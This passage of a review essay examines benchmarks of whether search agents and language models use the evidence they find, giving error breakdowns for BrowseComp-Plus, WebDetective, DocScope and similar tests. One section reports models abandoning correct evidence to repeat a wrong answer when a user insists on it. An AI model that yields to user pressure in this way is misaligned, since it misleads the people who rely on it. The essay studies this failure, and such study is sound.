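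Scores varied widely by question type. With the exact evidence, Gemini scored 96.34 on questions asking for links to web pages or code changes and 71.59 on questions about people, and no other model did better on the questions about people. Links appear in full in the evidence, so a model can copy them once it has identified the right ones. Questions about people more often require working out what someone did.

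Choubey and colleagues looked at 50 questions on which Gemini had scored zero and found faulty reasoning in 32, incomplete use of the evidence in 16 and no answer in 2. For DeepSeek-R1, the counts were 24, 11 and 15. Many of the reasoning errors concerned a product's previous release. The models said that current employees had worked on it when those employees had only discussed it. On a question about which customer had the most active bugs, both models counted the bugs that customers had reopened and left out those that nobody had ever fixed.

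The bug count is a clear mistake, but some of the other errors may come from how the researchers defined the correct answers. Their answer key follows a fixed procedure for each template, including rules for who counts as a contributor to a release. An experienced employee would know these conventions, but a model given only the records has to guess them. The supplied evidence can therefore include every relevant record and still lack a convention needed to reach the expected answer.

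The models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better. Scores on the same evidence range widely, from 61.73 to 85.76, which suggests that much of the gap depends on the model.

### Pages, regions and facts

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) breaks the use of evidence into smaller steps. Its benchmark has 1,124 questions about 273 PDF documents, which average 51 pages and contain many tables and charts. Each question concerns a single document, so the results cover combining information across pages and may not hold across documents. A language model wrote the questions, and the researchers discarded those that leading models could answer without the document. Thirteen annotators then wrote the answers and marked the relevant pages, the regions of those pages that held the evidence, and the facts in those regions.

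In the standard test, the model receives the complete document, so it already has everything it needs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 70.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-5.4 62.7%, Qwen3-VL-235B 51.4% and Ministral3-8B 36.2%. The researchers then helped these four models in three cumulative steps:

1. They supplied only the relevant pages.
2. They added the coordinates of the relevant regions on those pages.
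3. They added the facts in those regions, written out as sentences.

The first step raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy by 4.1 points and Qwen3-VL-235B's by 11.6. The second step added little. The third raised accuracy the most for all four models, bringing Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 92.0% and Ministral3-8B to 78.6%.

The third step gives the model much more than access to the evidence. If the answer depends on a bar in a chart, the annotator has already found the bar, read its height and written down the number. The three steps together added about 22 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and most of that gain came from supplying facts that had already been extracted. Feng and colleagues conclude that perceiving and extracting facts is the main bottleneck, and their manual review of nearly 200 errors supports this. In 76.5% of the cases where a model had the right page and region but stated the wrong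 fact, the cause was misreading, for example of a table, a chart or scanned text.

This makes DocScope quite different from BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents are plain text. A model that misreads a chart may have no trouble with the same number in a sentence. In the second step, the researchers described each region by its coordinates and didn't crop or enlarge the image. The step's small effect may mean that coordinates direct a model's attention poorly, and a cropped image could have helped more.

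Even with the facts written out, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 8% of the questions wrong and Ministral3-8B 21%. The models still had to understand the question and combine, count or calculate from the facts. In the manual review, of the errors where the model's evidence was mostly sound up to the final answer, 30.3% came from misunderstanding the question and 27.3% from faulty reasoning or arithmetic.

DocScope also asks models to show their evidence, and the results show the risk of relying on accuracy alone. Only 29% of GPT-5.4's correct answers came with the right pages, regions and facts. This figure overstates the problem, because models must mark regions by drawing boxes, which is a separate skill from reading them. When regions are ignored, about 57% of the correct answers had the right pages and facts. For the rest, the model either reached the right answer in some other way or failed to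 report its evidence properly.

### Small models

The lowest scores come from *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, which gave four models with 360 million to 7 billion parameters a passage containing the answer. The questions came from HotpotQA and from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google queries. The study first ran each model without documents to separate the questions the model could already answer from those it couldn't.

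On the questions they couldn't answer alone, the three smaller models matched the expected answer 0%, 10.0% and 12.8% of the time, in order of size, and the largest model matched it 14.6% of the time. The largest model scored 8.0% with ordinary retrieved passages, so the better passage nearly doubled a very low score. More lenient scoring would raise the 14.6% to about 21%. In 61% of its failures, the 7-billion-parameter model wrote something with no meaningful connection to the passage, and in another 24% it declined to answer.

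Supplying passages also made the models get some questions wrong that they could answer alone. Of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly without passages, it got only 58.4% right when given a passage containing the answer. Some of that loss may be due to wording, because the scoring required an exact match, so a full sentence containing the right answer counted as wrong. The prompt doesn't seem to be the main cause. In a smaller trial with ordinary search results, telling the 3-billion-parameter model to use the passages only if they helped raised its score from 12.0% to 12.5%, still below the 19.5% it scored without any passages.

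I would be wrong to read these figures as scores with all the needed documents, though, because of how the study chose its passages.

The study searched a sample of about 2% of English Wikipedia for any passage containing the answer as a string of words. For the question of which country the Jutland Peninsula is in, a passage on Danish football could qualify if it contained the word "Denmark". A model that says it can't tell from such a passage is right. The study acknowledges that some matches may be incidental. Dropping the lowest-scoring 15% of passages changed little, but that check would miss the problem if it were widespread. HotpotQA's questions need two passages, but the test guaranteed only one passage containing the answer.

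Other results suggest that this matters a lot. In Xia's supplied-evidence test on HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-14B, which is from the same family but has twice as many parameters, reached an F1 of 0.767. Ministral3-8B scored 78.6% on DocScope when given the facts in writing. Neither comparison is exact, because the scoring differs and the small-model study also compressed its models to save memory. But the 85% failure rate probably reflects unsuitable passages and strict scoring as well as the limits of small models.

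### Which tasks keep a gap

Part of the disagreement between these studies comes from where they start. A simple way to compare them is to ask what share of the original shortfall disappears. GPT-4.1's error rate on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 64.6% to 6.5%, so 90% of its errors disappeared. (This differs from Xia's recovered share, which measures from the score without evidence.)

| Test and model | Starting point | Score at start | What the researchers supplied | Score after | Shortfall removed |
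|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-4.1 | Own searches | 35.4 | Evidence documents | 93.5 | 90% |
| BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-32B | Own searches | 10.4 | Evidence documents | 83.3 | 81% |
| HERB, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Own searches | 25.4 | Exact evidence | 85.8 | 81% |
| HERB, Gemini 2.5 Flash | All of a product's records | 76.6 | Exact evidence | 85.8 | 39% |
| DocScope, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole document | 70.5 | Relevant pages | about 75 | 14% |
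| DocScope, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole document | 70.5 | Pages, regions and facts | 92.0 | 73% |

Compared with letting the model do its own searches, supplying the evidence removed 81% of Gemini's shortfall on HERB, the same share as for Qwen3-32B on BrowseComp-Plus. The gain is small when the model already had the evidence and the researchers only removed everything else, as in the fourth and fifth rows. That gain doesn't measure how much accuracy an agent loses by failing to find documents.

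Starting accuracy doesn't explain the errors that remain once the documents are supplied. Comparisons within each study are more informative about the causes than comparing BrowseComp-Plus with HERB or DocScope, which can't settle the question because the models and scoring differ. GPT-OSS-120B lost 9 points when the same evidence was in another language. Gemini scored 25 points lower on questions about people than on questions about links, although it had the exact evidence for both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained far more from written facts than from having only the relevant pages.

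In each of these cases, the model did worse when it had more to do after receiving the evidence. Supplying the documents is nearly enough when one short answer is needed and a few plain-text documents, in a language the model reads well, point to it. Accuracy still falls short when the model has to read a value off a chart, decide who counts as a contributor, or collect every bug and leave out those already fixed.

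## When search agents answer wrongly, had they already found the evidence?

On BrowseComp-Plus, search agents that answered wrongly usually had not found the evidence. Liu and Zhu ran six agents on its 830 questions and classified every wrong or missing answer. For five of the agents, 51.6% to 64.1% of these failures were retrieval gaps, meaning that no gold document had appeared in any of the agent's search results. For the sixth, Kimi K2.6, 52.0% were utilization gaps, meaning that at least one gold document had appeared.

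*Demystifying Deep Search* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly the opposite on its own benchmark. The strongest models had the facts they needed for more than 70% of the questions, but answered only about half of all questions correctly. The studies differ in the kinds of questions they use and in when they count an agent as having the evidence.

### Retrieval gaps and utilization gaps

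Liu and Zhu's six agents run on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each had the same two tools, the same retriever and limits of 128 turns and 150 minutes per question, so differences in the results come mostly from the models.

| Agent | Correct | Gold documents found | Runs with no answer | Median searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 52.0% | 12.8% | 33 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 64.2% | 38.0% | 30 |
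| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 63.0% | 1.3% | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 75.4% | 0.7% | 21 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 78.2% | 16.5% | 22 |
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 78.7% | 9.8% | 14 |

The rule for sorting failures only compares document labels, so no language model has to judge why the agent failed.

It groups runs that ended without an answer with other failures, and these runs make up about four fifths of Tongyi DeepResearch's failures and more than half of Kimi K2.6's. When Liu and Zhu counted only the questions that the agents had answered, the share of failures that were retrieval gaps fell from 56.9% to 39.0% for Tongyi and from 48.0% to 24.4% for Kimi. So when Kimi gave a wrong answer, a gold document had been in its search results about three times out of four.

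Liu and Zhu's percentages imply that about 62% of Tongyi's unanswered runs, and 69% of Kimi's, had found no gold document, so both agents mostly ran out of room or time on questions where the search had failed. Liu and Zhu say Tongyi's share of retrieval gaps dropped because many of its unanswered runs had already retrieved gold documents, but removing such runs would raise that share, so they can't explain the drop.

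In 55% to 67% of retrieval gaps, depending on the agent, the search results contained none of the documents that annotators had marked as evidence, so the agent had probably been looking in the wrong place. In the rest, the agent had found some evidence but no document with the answer.

Utilization gaps divide similarly, by whether all or only some of the gold documents had appeared. All of them had appeared in 71.4% of Kimi's utilization gaps, or about 37% of all its failures. Only some had appeared in 43.2% of gpt-oss-120b's utilization gaps, so some of those failures may be search failures too.

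Liu and Zhu also tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, by supplying the evidence directly. The model answered 87.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence documents and 87.4% when given only the gold ones. The gold documents were therefore enough for GPT-4o, and checking whether an agent found them is a reasonable way to judge whether it had the evidence it needed. The test doesn't show that a single gold document is enough when a question has several.

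Some utilization gaps may only be badly formatted answers. Liu and Zhu compared the spelling of each wrong answer with that of the correct one and estimated that 19.9% of Kimi's wrong answers and 18.6% of GLM 5.1's differed mainly in form. These estimates are probably too high, because GPT-4o had already judged these answers wrong when its task was to compare content, not punctuation. The spelling measure also doesn't separate formatting slips from real mistakes. It gives the years 1987 and 1997 a similarity of 0.75, which falls in the range that Liu and Zhu count as a format error.

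### What agents do during a failed search

Searching more did not make the agents more accurate. GLM 5.1 was the most accurate and made the fewest searches, while gpt-oss-120b was the least accurate and made the most.

Across the six agents, accuracy correlated much more strongly with recall, the share of evidence documents found in the first 25 searches (0.99), than with the amount of text in the agent's context (0.16). Six agents are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, and a generally better model might be better at both searching and answering without one causing the other.

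Comparing agents on the same question is more convincing because it holds the difficulty fixed. On the 366 questions where only some agents retrieved a gold document, those agents were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Differences in recall also accounted for 56% to 60% of each stronger agent's advantage over gpt-oss-120b.

Liu and Zhu take the 2.2% as a sign that agents hardly ever answer from memory, and therefore that recall is not just a proxy for what a model already knows. *LiveBrowseComp* gives a reason to doubt this. It tested three of the same models on these questions without tools, and each solved 22.5% to 25.5% of them at least once in four attempts.

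Memory can raise recall as well, because a model can guess the answer and then search for it by name. *LiveBrowseComp* traced where the key information in each query had first appeared, and for every model it examined, more than half of the queries started from something in the model's own reasoning and not from a retrieved document. Some of what looks like skill at searching may therefore be good guessing. (Liu and Zhu acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the two.)

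Liu and Zhu divided each run into episodes, each made up of one search and any pages the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, 77.5% to 93.6% of episodes added no new evidence document.

Failed runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but they found their last new piece of evidence only 0.6 to 6.7 episodes later than successful runs did. Almost all the extra length came after that last piece of evidence. Liu and Zhu estimate that stopping every run after 20 searches would have kept 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming the agent would have given the same answer when stopped early.

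Teaching these agents when to stop would save money but fix few of the wrong answers, since about half to two thirds of the failed runs had never found a gold document. An agent in that position has a good reason to keep looking, but its new queries don't turn up anything new.

One question asks for the official bird of a state, identified by clues such as its population growth and its border with a region of a neighbouring country. The answer is the mountain bluebird, the state bird of Idaho. GLM 5.1 took the border clue to mean that the state could be outside the United States, settled on Uttarakhand in India, explained away the other clues and answered with a Himalayan pheasant. Kimi K2.6 made about as many searches (37, compared with GLM 5.1's 38), but it went through one candidate state after another and got the right answer.

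Kimi's approach failed on another question, where it made 90 searches without identifying the author of an article. GLM 5.1 found the author by settling one clue at a time. Neither style was better on every question. GLM 5.1 was right and Kimi wrong on 109 questions, and the reverse was true on 68.

All six agents used the same retriever, so Liu and Zhu attribute the 26-point spread in gold recall to the agents' queries. This is mostly right, but at least one agent also had a formatting problem. The search tool rejected about one in nine of Tongyi's searches because it didn't accept their format.

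### Did the agent read what it found?

An apparent utilization gap can be a failure of access if the agent saw only the 512-token preview of a gold document and the answer appeared later in the document. The agents opened an average of 1.2 to 3.8 pages per question, so they saw only the preview of most documents.

The preview probably left out the answer fairly often, since GPT-4.1 scored 8 points higher on the same benchmark when it could open whole documents.

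Incomplete gold labels cause the opposite error. When an agent finds a relevant document but misreads it, the mistake can look like a retrieval failure if the document wasn't labeled as evidence. The two errors partly cancel out, but the published totals don't show by how much.

Wang and colleagues use three categories, which separate finding a page from reading it:

- **Retrieval failure:** no gold page appeared in the results.
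- **Selection failure:** a gold page appeared, but the agent didn't open any part of it.
- **Synthesis failure:** the agent opened at least part of a gold page and still answered wrongly.

They illustrate selection failure with a question about a mosque. The correct answer was Taj-ul-Masajid, and the agent's search results listed three of the four gold pages. The agent instead opened two sections of a different page, a list of the largest mosques, and answered Faisal Mosque. Under Liu and Zhu's rule, this would count as a utilization gap, although the agent hadn't read the evidence.

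By contrast, an agent opened part of a gold page containing the answer "Red" but answered "white", so it had the evidence and misused it.

The line between selection and synthesis depends on the length of the previews. Wang and colleagues' search tool, Sieve, shows a 25-token extract from each page, so an agent that doesn't open the page has seen very little of it. Liu and Zhu's previews are 20 times as long, so some of their agents could have read the evidence without opening a page.

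Wang and colleagues ran Tongyi DeepResearch on their version of BrowseComp-Plus and found retrieval failures on 42.7% to 46.5% of all questions. The agent got roughly two thirds of the questions wrong, so about two thirds of its errors were retrieval failures, somewhat more than the 56.9% that Liu and Zhu report for the same model. The figures are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues used weaker retrievers and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected wording. In both studies, most of the failures happened before a gold document appeared.

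Even when an agent opens a page, it may not receive the right passage. *Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) tracked passages through a search tool that retrieves pages, ranks them and extracts the passages that look most useful. The agent ran on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and also answered questions from BrowseComp-Plus. Of the supporting passages that reached the extraction stage, 42.7% never reached the agent. Later searches recovered only a minority of the passages the tool had first left out.

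This rate is for one tool and wouldn't apply to Liu and Zhu's, which returns the start of each document. Some of the lost passages may also have repeated facts the agent received elsewhere. But a study could still record a page as found when the tool had discarded the useful part.

*LiveBrowseComp* tried to measure directly whether models use the evidence they find. Each time a search returned evidence supporting the answer, the study checked whether that evidence appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. It appeared 24.7% to 32.2% of the time across the four models tested.

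The low rate is good evidence that agents often pass over a useful result when it first appears, but it doesn't mean that they fail to use the evidence on two thirds of the questions. An agent may retrieve the same document five times and need it only once, in which case four of the five retrievals count as unused. It may also come back to a document after more than three rounds.

### Questions without hints

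Song and colleagues designed WebDetective, a benchmark of 200 questions about facts on Wikipedia, to test whether a model could work out which facts it needed. They argue that most benchmarks reveal which facts are needed.

A typical multi-hop question, such as "Who is the husband of the stepmother of the brother of Kane Cornes?", includes the steps the model should take. BrowseComp questions leave out the steps but list clues that identify the answer. WebDetective questions have neither, as in "Who is the father of Kane Cornes?"

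It would normally be easy to look up the father of Kane Cornes, an Australian footballer. But Song and colleagues hid names in their copy of Wikipedia, so an agent can discover each person in a chain only by visiting the previous person's page. From Kane's page it learns of his brother Chad, from Chad's page of his stepmother Nicole, and from Nicole's page of her husband Graham, who is Kane's father.

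The chain does not strictly prove the answer. If Kane and Chad shared only a mother, Chad's stepmother would be married to a man who was not Kane's father. Two people checked about 450 questions that had passed the automatic tests and kept 200, judging partly by whether the evidence led logically to the answer. This example suggests that they accepted reasonable inferences as well as certain ones.

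Song and colleagues tested 25 models from 2025, with limits of 40 tool calls and 32,000 tokens of context. The models' developers have since released much stronger ones, so the scores are useful mainly for understanding the method.

A model has sufficient knowledge for a question if it has every fact in the chain. It has a fact if it visited the page that contains it or, in a separate test, correctly completed a sentence such as "Kane Cornes has brother ..." from memory. A model also qualifies if a language-model judge can answer the question from the pages the model visited, even if those pages don't follow the expected chain.

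| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Correct answers | Utilization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 50.5% | 49.58% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 50.5% | 56.19% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.0% | 44.5% | 48.54% |
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 56.0% | 49.40% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 72.5% | 21.5% | 24.19% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 16.0% | 24.0% | 10.73% |

Grok-4 had the highest utilization score of any model, at 56.19%. Song and colleagues conclude that combining facts is harder for models than gathering them.

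The utilization score is easy to misread as the share of questions a model gets right when it has the facts. It is actually an F1 score, which also falls whenever a model attempts a question without sufficient knowledge. If $S$ is the number of questions with sufficient knowledge, $A$ the number attempted and $C$ the number that the model answered correctly with sufficient knowledge, then

$$F1 = \frac{2C}{S + A}.$$

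For GPT-5, $S$ is 158. The published percentages imply that it attempted 197 questions and that $C$ is 88, which gives a utilization score of 176/355, or 49.58%. So GPT-5 answered 56% of the questions correctly when it had sufficient knowledge. By the same calculation, Grok-4 answered about 57% correctly. Grok-4's utilization score is higher mainly because it declined more questions.

Song and colleagues also compare GPT-5's 79.0% for sufficient knowledge with its "generation score" of 23.21%. This comparison makes the loss look much larger than it is. The generation score is the average of the utilization score and a score for declining at the right times, multiplied by the share of questions with sufficient knowledge. A model that had the facts for 79% of the questions, answered all of those correctly and never declined would get a generation score of only 35%.

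It is fairer to count GPT-5's errors. Of the 99 questions it got wrong or left unanswered, it had sufficient knowledge for 70, or 71%. That is well above the 36% to 52% of failures that Liu and Zhu class as utilization gaps.

### Does sufficient knowledge mean having the evidence?

The main problem with this comparison is that WebDetective also counts what a model knows from memory. Suppose a model never visits Chad's page but can complete a sentence about his stepmother when asked directly. It has sufficient knowledge by Song and colleagues' definition, although the text was never in its context and nothing during the search prompted it to think about her. In the terms used for Liu and Zhu's agents, the model may have had an access problem.

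The measure can also miss knowledge a model has. GPT-OSS-120B answered more questions correctly than the measure indicated it had the knowledge for, and GPT-5 answered 13 of its 42 "insufficient" questions correctly. These answers may have come from lucky guesses, from facts the sentence tests failed to bring out, or from a shorter route that combined a visited page with memory. Song and colleagues credit some of those routes in a separate search score.

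When a model had sufficient knowledge but answered wrongly, Song and colleagues asked it the question again, giving it only the relevant evidence from the pages it had visited. If it still failed, they called this forgetting, because the model had not filled in the missing facts that it could recall separately. If it now succeeded, they attributed the original error to the clutter of the search.

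*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, defines the two rates as shares of the failures with sufficient knowledge. Every such failure belongs to one group or the other, so the rates should add up to 100%. GPT-5's rates, 17.72% and 32.91%, add up to 50.6%. They match 28 and 52 of the 158 questions for which it had sufficient knowledge, so the published rates seem to be shares of all those questions rather than of the failures alone.

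If so, GPT-5 could answer 52 of its 70 failed questions once it saw the relevant evidence without the rest of the search. (The two counts add up to 80 and not 70, so the forgetting count probably includes some questions that it had answered correctly the first time.)

Song and colleagues conclude that forgetting is a bigger problem than being led astray, because its rate was 10.35 points higher on average. Without GPT-OSS-120B, two Qwen3 models and Doubao-1.6-Flash, the average difference was less than one point. For the five most accurate models, being led astray was at least as common as forgetting.

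The way Song and colleagues chose their questions also affects the forgetting rate. They kept a question only if Qwen3-235B passed three tests:

1. It couldn't answer from the question alone.
2. It answered correctly when given every sentence in the chain.
3. It failed when any one of those sentences was missing.

The second test shows that combining the facts was not the obstacle. A model from 2025 combined them correctly for all 200 questions when given only the right sentences. The thinking version of the same model, working as a search agent, answered 21.5% correctly. The comparison is a little unfair because the benchmark includes only questions that the model got right in the test, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main explanation.

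The third test selects questions on which Qwen3-235B doesn't fill in a missing fact from memory, so some of the forgetting is inevitable. The thinking version later failed to fill in missing facts in 63.45% of cases, which was largely the behaviour the benchmark had selected for. For this model, "forgetting" mostly means that it hadn't visited part of the chain.

WebDetective's best-supported finding, then, is that models lose track of the answer while they search. Song and colleagues describe agents that found Chad but refused to open his page, searched again for people they had already found, or gave up after a few failed attempts. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests agents on Korean web questions, describes a related pattern. The agent finds a set of possible answers for each clue separately, but never checks which candidate fits all the clues.

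*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often search agents that answer wrongly had already found the evidence. Annotators marked the earliest decisive mistake in each of 1,243 failed runs by eight open-weight models on five search benchmarks. The most common cause, at 27.2%, was mishandling candidate answers. In 45.9% of the runs, the mistake came in the final third of the run.

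These percentages cover only some failures, because Liang and colleagues kept only runs in which an annotator could point to a mistake and justify it from the record. An agent that searched sensibly but was unlucky might not be included. One person labelled each run, starting from a language model's suggestions, so another annotator might have chosen a different step in some cases.

### Why the two studies disagree

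BrowseComp-Plus questions give the agent no obvious place to start searching. WebDetective names a starting page, and 86% of its questions need only two or three steps from there. Each page links to the next, so the agent's main difficulty is recognising which link matters. Unsurprisingly, more of the failures on BrowseComp-Plus than on WebDetective happen before the evidence appears.

Wang and colleagues' results support this explanation because they tested the same agent on different questions. On BrowseComp-Plus, retrieval failures were the largest group of errors. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which have multi-hop questions, synthesis failures occurred on 48.2% to 60.1% of all questions, and at least one gold page appeared in the search results about 95% of the time.

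The synthesis figure is probably too high. HotpotQA questions need two articles, but Wang and colleagues' rule requires only that the agent opened one gold page, so failing to find the second can count as a synthesis failure. Their scoring also rejected correct answers that were worded differently from the reference answer. Neither problem is likely to reverse the pattern, because cases where the agent found no gold page were so rare.

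The papers also disagree because they define finding the evidence differently. Liu and Zhu require one gold document in the search results and don't count facts recalled from memory. Song and colleagues require every fact in the chain, but they do count facts recalled from memory.

In a second experiment, Liu and Zhu ran four of the agents on 200 BrowseComp questions using the open web, where there are no gold labels. A language model instead judged whether the facts each agent had gathered were enough together to answer the question. By this stricter rule, 68% to 88% of the failures were retrieval gaps. Requiring complete evidence could explain at least part of the increase, but the open web may also be harder to search than a fixed collection. Applying both rules to the same runs would separate the two effects.

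## Why can a model hold the right passage and still answer wrongly?

To learn why agents fail even when they have the evidence, an experimenter has to hold the evidence fixed and change something else. Counting how often failed agents had the evidence doesn't separate the possible causes.

### Listing a page without opening it

Pagadala and colleagues intervened at several points in an agent's search. They ran Qwen3.5-35B on 25 BrowseComp-Plus questions and Nemotron-3-Nano-30B on 26, all questions that the model had previously answered wrongly from memory. Each agent worked under four conditions:

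- It searched as usual.
- It searched as usual, but the researchers put a gold page at the top of its first list of results.
- It began with a neutral passage in its context, which didn't settle the question, and could then search.
- It began with a decisive passage in its context, which did settle the question, and could then search.

They ran every condition twice, once with the model's earlier wrong answer in the conversation as a tentative guess and once without it.

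| | Nemotron, without / with the wrong guess | Qwen3.5, without / with the wrong guess |
|---|---|---|
| Usual search: gold page listed | 42% / 31% | 44% / 44% |
| Usual search: decisive source opened | 19% / 8% | 24% / 32% |
| Gold page listed first: decisive source opened | 38% / 46% | 40% / 36% |
| Decisive passage in context: correct answers | 12 / 9 of 26 | 23 / 21 of 25 |

Even when a gold page was listed first, the agents opened a decisive source in fewer than half of the episodes. Listing the page first raised Qwen3.5's accuracy by 22.0 points. Nemotron's accuracy rose by 10.0 points, but that gain could be chance, since its 95% interval runs from −4.1 to 25.0.

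Putting the decisive passage in the context helped more. It raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron, compared with a neutral passage. This is the fairest comparison because in both conditions the agent received a passage in the same place and could search afterwards.

An agent that doesn't open a page in its search results still lacks access to the evidence on it, so better search results can leave accuracy unchanged. In a separate comparison on 100 questions, Pagadala and colleagues gave the agents 20 results per search instead of five. Gold-document recall rose by 8.6 points, but the agents opened gold pages no more often, and accuracy changed by 0.5 points (95% interval −5.0 to 6.0).

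The experiment doesn't show why agents skip these pages. One possible reason is that the short previews left out the part that matched the question's clues.

### Failing to stop

Nemotron answered correctly in only 21 of 51 completed episodes that began with the decisive passage in its context. Given the same passages and questions without a search tool, it was right 93 times out of 104 (89%), so it could evidently understand the passages.

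In 19 of the 51 episodes, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit, then returned nothing when asked for a final answer. Of the 26 answers that the scorer could read, 21 were right.

The model had the evidence but did not state an answer, so this is a failure to use evidence but not a failure to integrate it. Most of Tongyi's and Kimi's unanswered runs differ in that the model did not have the evidence.

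The settings may have contributed. Pagadala and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning in these runs and limited most replies to 4,096 tokens. But with the same settings and the decisive passage, Qwen3.5 ran out of rounds without a readable answer only once, so the settings can't be the whole cause. Nemotron might still stop more reliably with reasoning switched on.

A few of the apparent failures were correct answers that the scorer rejected because the answer line was in bold type. Accepting them raises Nemotron's total from 21 to 25.

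In a side test, this kind of scoring error made a small model, Qwen3-4B, appear to get 154 of 400 answers right when the conversation contained no wrong guess, and none of 400 when it did. The scorer was treating a source label after the answer as part of the answer. Once the researchers removed the label, all 800 answers were correct.

### Loyalty to an earlier answer

Pagadala and colleagues ran a larger experiment, without search, to test whether an earlier mistake makes a model misuse good evidence. Four models first answered BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory. The researchers kept the questions each model got wrong, which gave them 1,843 model-question pairs. They then asked each question again and supplied passages from the evidence documents, either with or without the wrong answer earlier in the conversation.

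In one version, the model's earlier turn confidently stated the wrong answer. In another, the user claimed to be certain of that answer and asked the model to confirm it. The passages and their order stayed the same.

| Model | Accuracy with no earlier answer | Change after its own confident answer | Change when the user insists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 93.7% | 0.0 points | −3.5 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 96.5% | −1.1 points | −2.4 points |
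| gpt-oss-120b | 94.9% | −2.0 points | −12.6 points |
| Nemotron | 73.2% | −16.1 points | −32.9 points |

Only Nemotron had a serious problem with repeating its own earlier wrong answers. Of the 383 questions it answered correctly when it had given no earlier answer, it repeated its mistake on 82 after stating it confidently and on 166 when the user insisted.

gpt-oss-120b reacted differently to the insistent user. It lost 67 correct answers, but 34 of them became abstentions and only 19 became agreement with the user. Some of these abstentions may just be refusals to confirm a false claim, since the user had asked for confirmation.

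The passages that Pagadala and colleagues call "complete" evidence in this experiment are extracts from all the evidence documents, up to 3,000 words in total. The researchers checked that the answer appeared somewhere in the extracts as a string of words, but not that the extracts contained every step needed to prove it.

Missing steps alone can't explain the drop, because each model had the same passages in both conditions, but they could make a model more likely to fall back on its earlier answer. A smaller test on nine questions used excerpts that a language model had judged decisive, and presented the wrong answer only as a tentative guess. Five models gave 180 responses, half of them after the wrong guess, and no response repeated it. With the "complete" passages, Nemotron repeated a tentative guess 7.5% of the time. Clearer evidence may explain the difference, but the nine questions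 may also have been easier to answer.

When the agents had to search for evidence themselves, they repeated a wrong guess mostly in runs where they hadn't read that evidence. On 100 questions, adding the guess to the conversation raised the share of answers that repeated it from 2% to 10% for Qwen3.5 and from 3% to 21% for Nemotron. Nemotron hadn't retrieved a gold page in any of the 21 runs where it repeated the guess. Qwen3.5 had retrieved a gold page in eight of its ten such runs but had opened it in only three.

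The guess also didn't clearly lower overall accuracy, which went from 29% to 26% for Qwen3.5 and from 13% to 19% for Nemotron. So although a model can stick to a guess despite good evidence, in these searches the models mostly kept the guess when evidence was missing.

### Taking the wrong value from the right page

A model can also copy the wrong figure from the right page, even when it has no earlier answer to stick to. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions that people wrote about charts, tables and page layouts in PDF documents. Nine models answered 1,452 test questions using images of the pages.

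In one condition, a model received only the gold pages. In another, it received the three pages a search tool ranked highest. Sometimes these included every gold page, so the model had all the evidence it needed plus one or two other pages.

In those cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored 1.9 to 4.2 points lower than with the gold pages alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 19.9 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 25.9. In 87% of these Gemini errors, the model cited the right page but took the wrong value from it.

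The Gemini models used a different search tool from the Claude models and GPT-6 Astra, so the extra pages differed too. This probably isn't the main reason for the gap. GPT-5.5 used the same search tool as the Gemini models, and its overall accuracy was only 4.7 points lower with retrieved pages than with gold pages, compared with 14.6 points lower for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 18.7 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Gemini models are also older, and newer models may be better at ignoring an extra page.

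Even without extra pages, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored only 81.7%. Tables were the hardest material, and no model scored above 76.0% on them. To test whether the models were misreading the tables, Sourati and colleagues kept the gold pages and added typed copies of the relevant tables. GPT-5.4's accuracy on table questions rose by 13.2 points. Its accuracy rose from 27.7% to 68.5% on tables from financial reports, but by only 5.7 points on tables from academic documents.

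The typed copies also showed the model which tables mattered, so the gain didn't come only from easier reading. But typed copies of the academic tables gave the same hint and helped little, which suggests GPT-5.4's main problem with the financial tables was reading them.

Most of these are extraction failures. For 84.6% of the questions about tables and layouts, all the evidence was on one page, so few required combining facts from different pages.

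### Distractors that resemble the evidence

Extra text does more damage when it resembles what the model is looking for. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant material to 11 existing tests, two of which ask multi-hop questions about supplied documents. The material was either random or chosen to look relevant without helping. (For the two multi-hop tests, the look-alike passages came from the original benchmarks.)

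| Model | MuSiQue: clean | MuSiQue: random documents | MuSiQue: look-alikes | MultihopRAG: clean | MultihopRAG: random documents | MultihopRAG: look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 | 84.0 | 81.0 | 33.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 | 77.0 | 74.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 | 65.0 | 60.0 | 28.0 |

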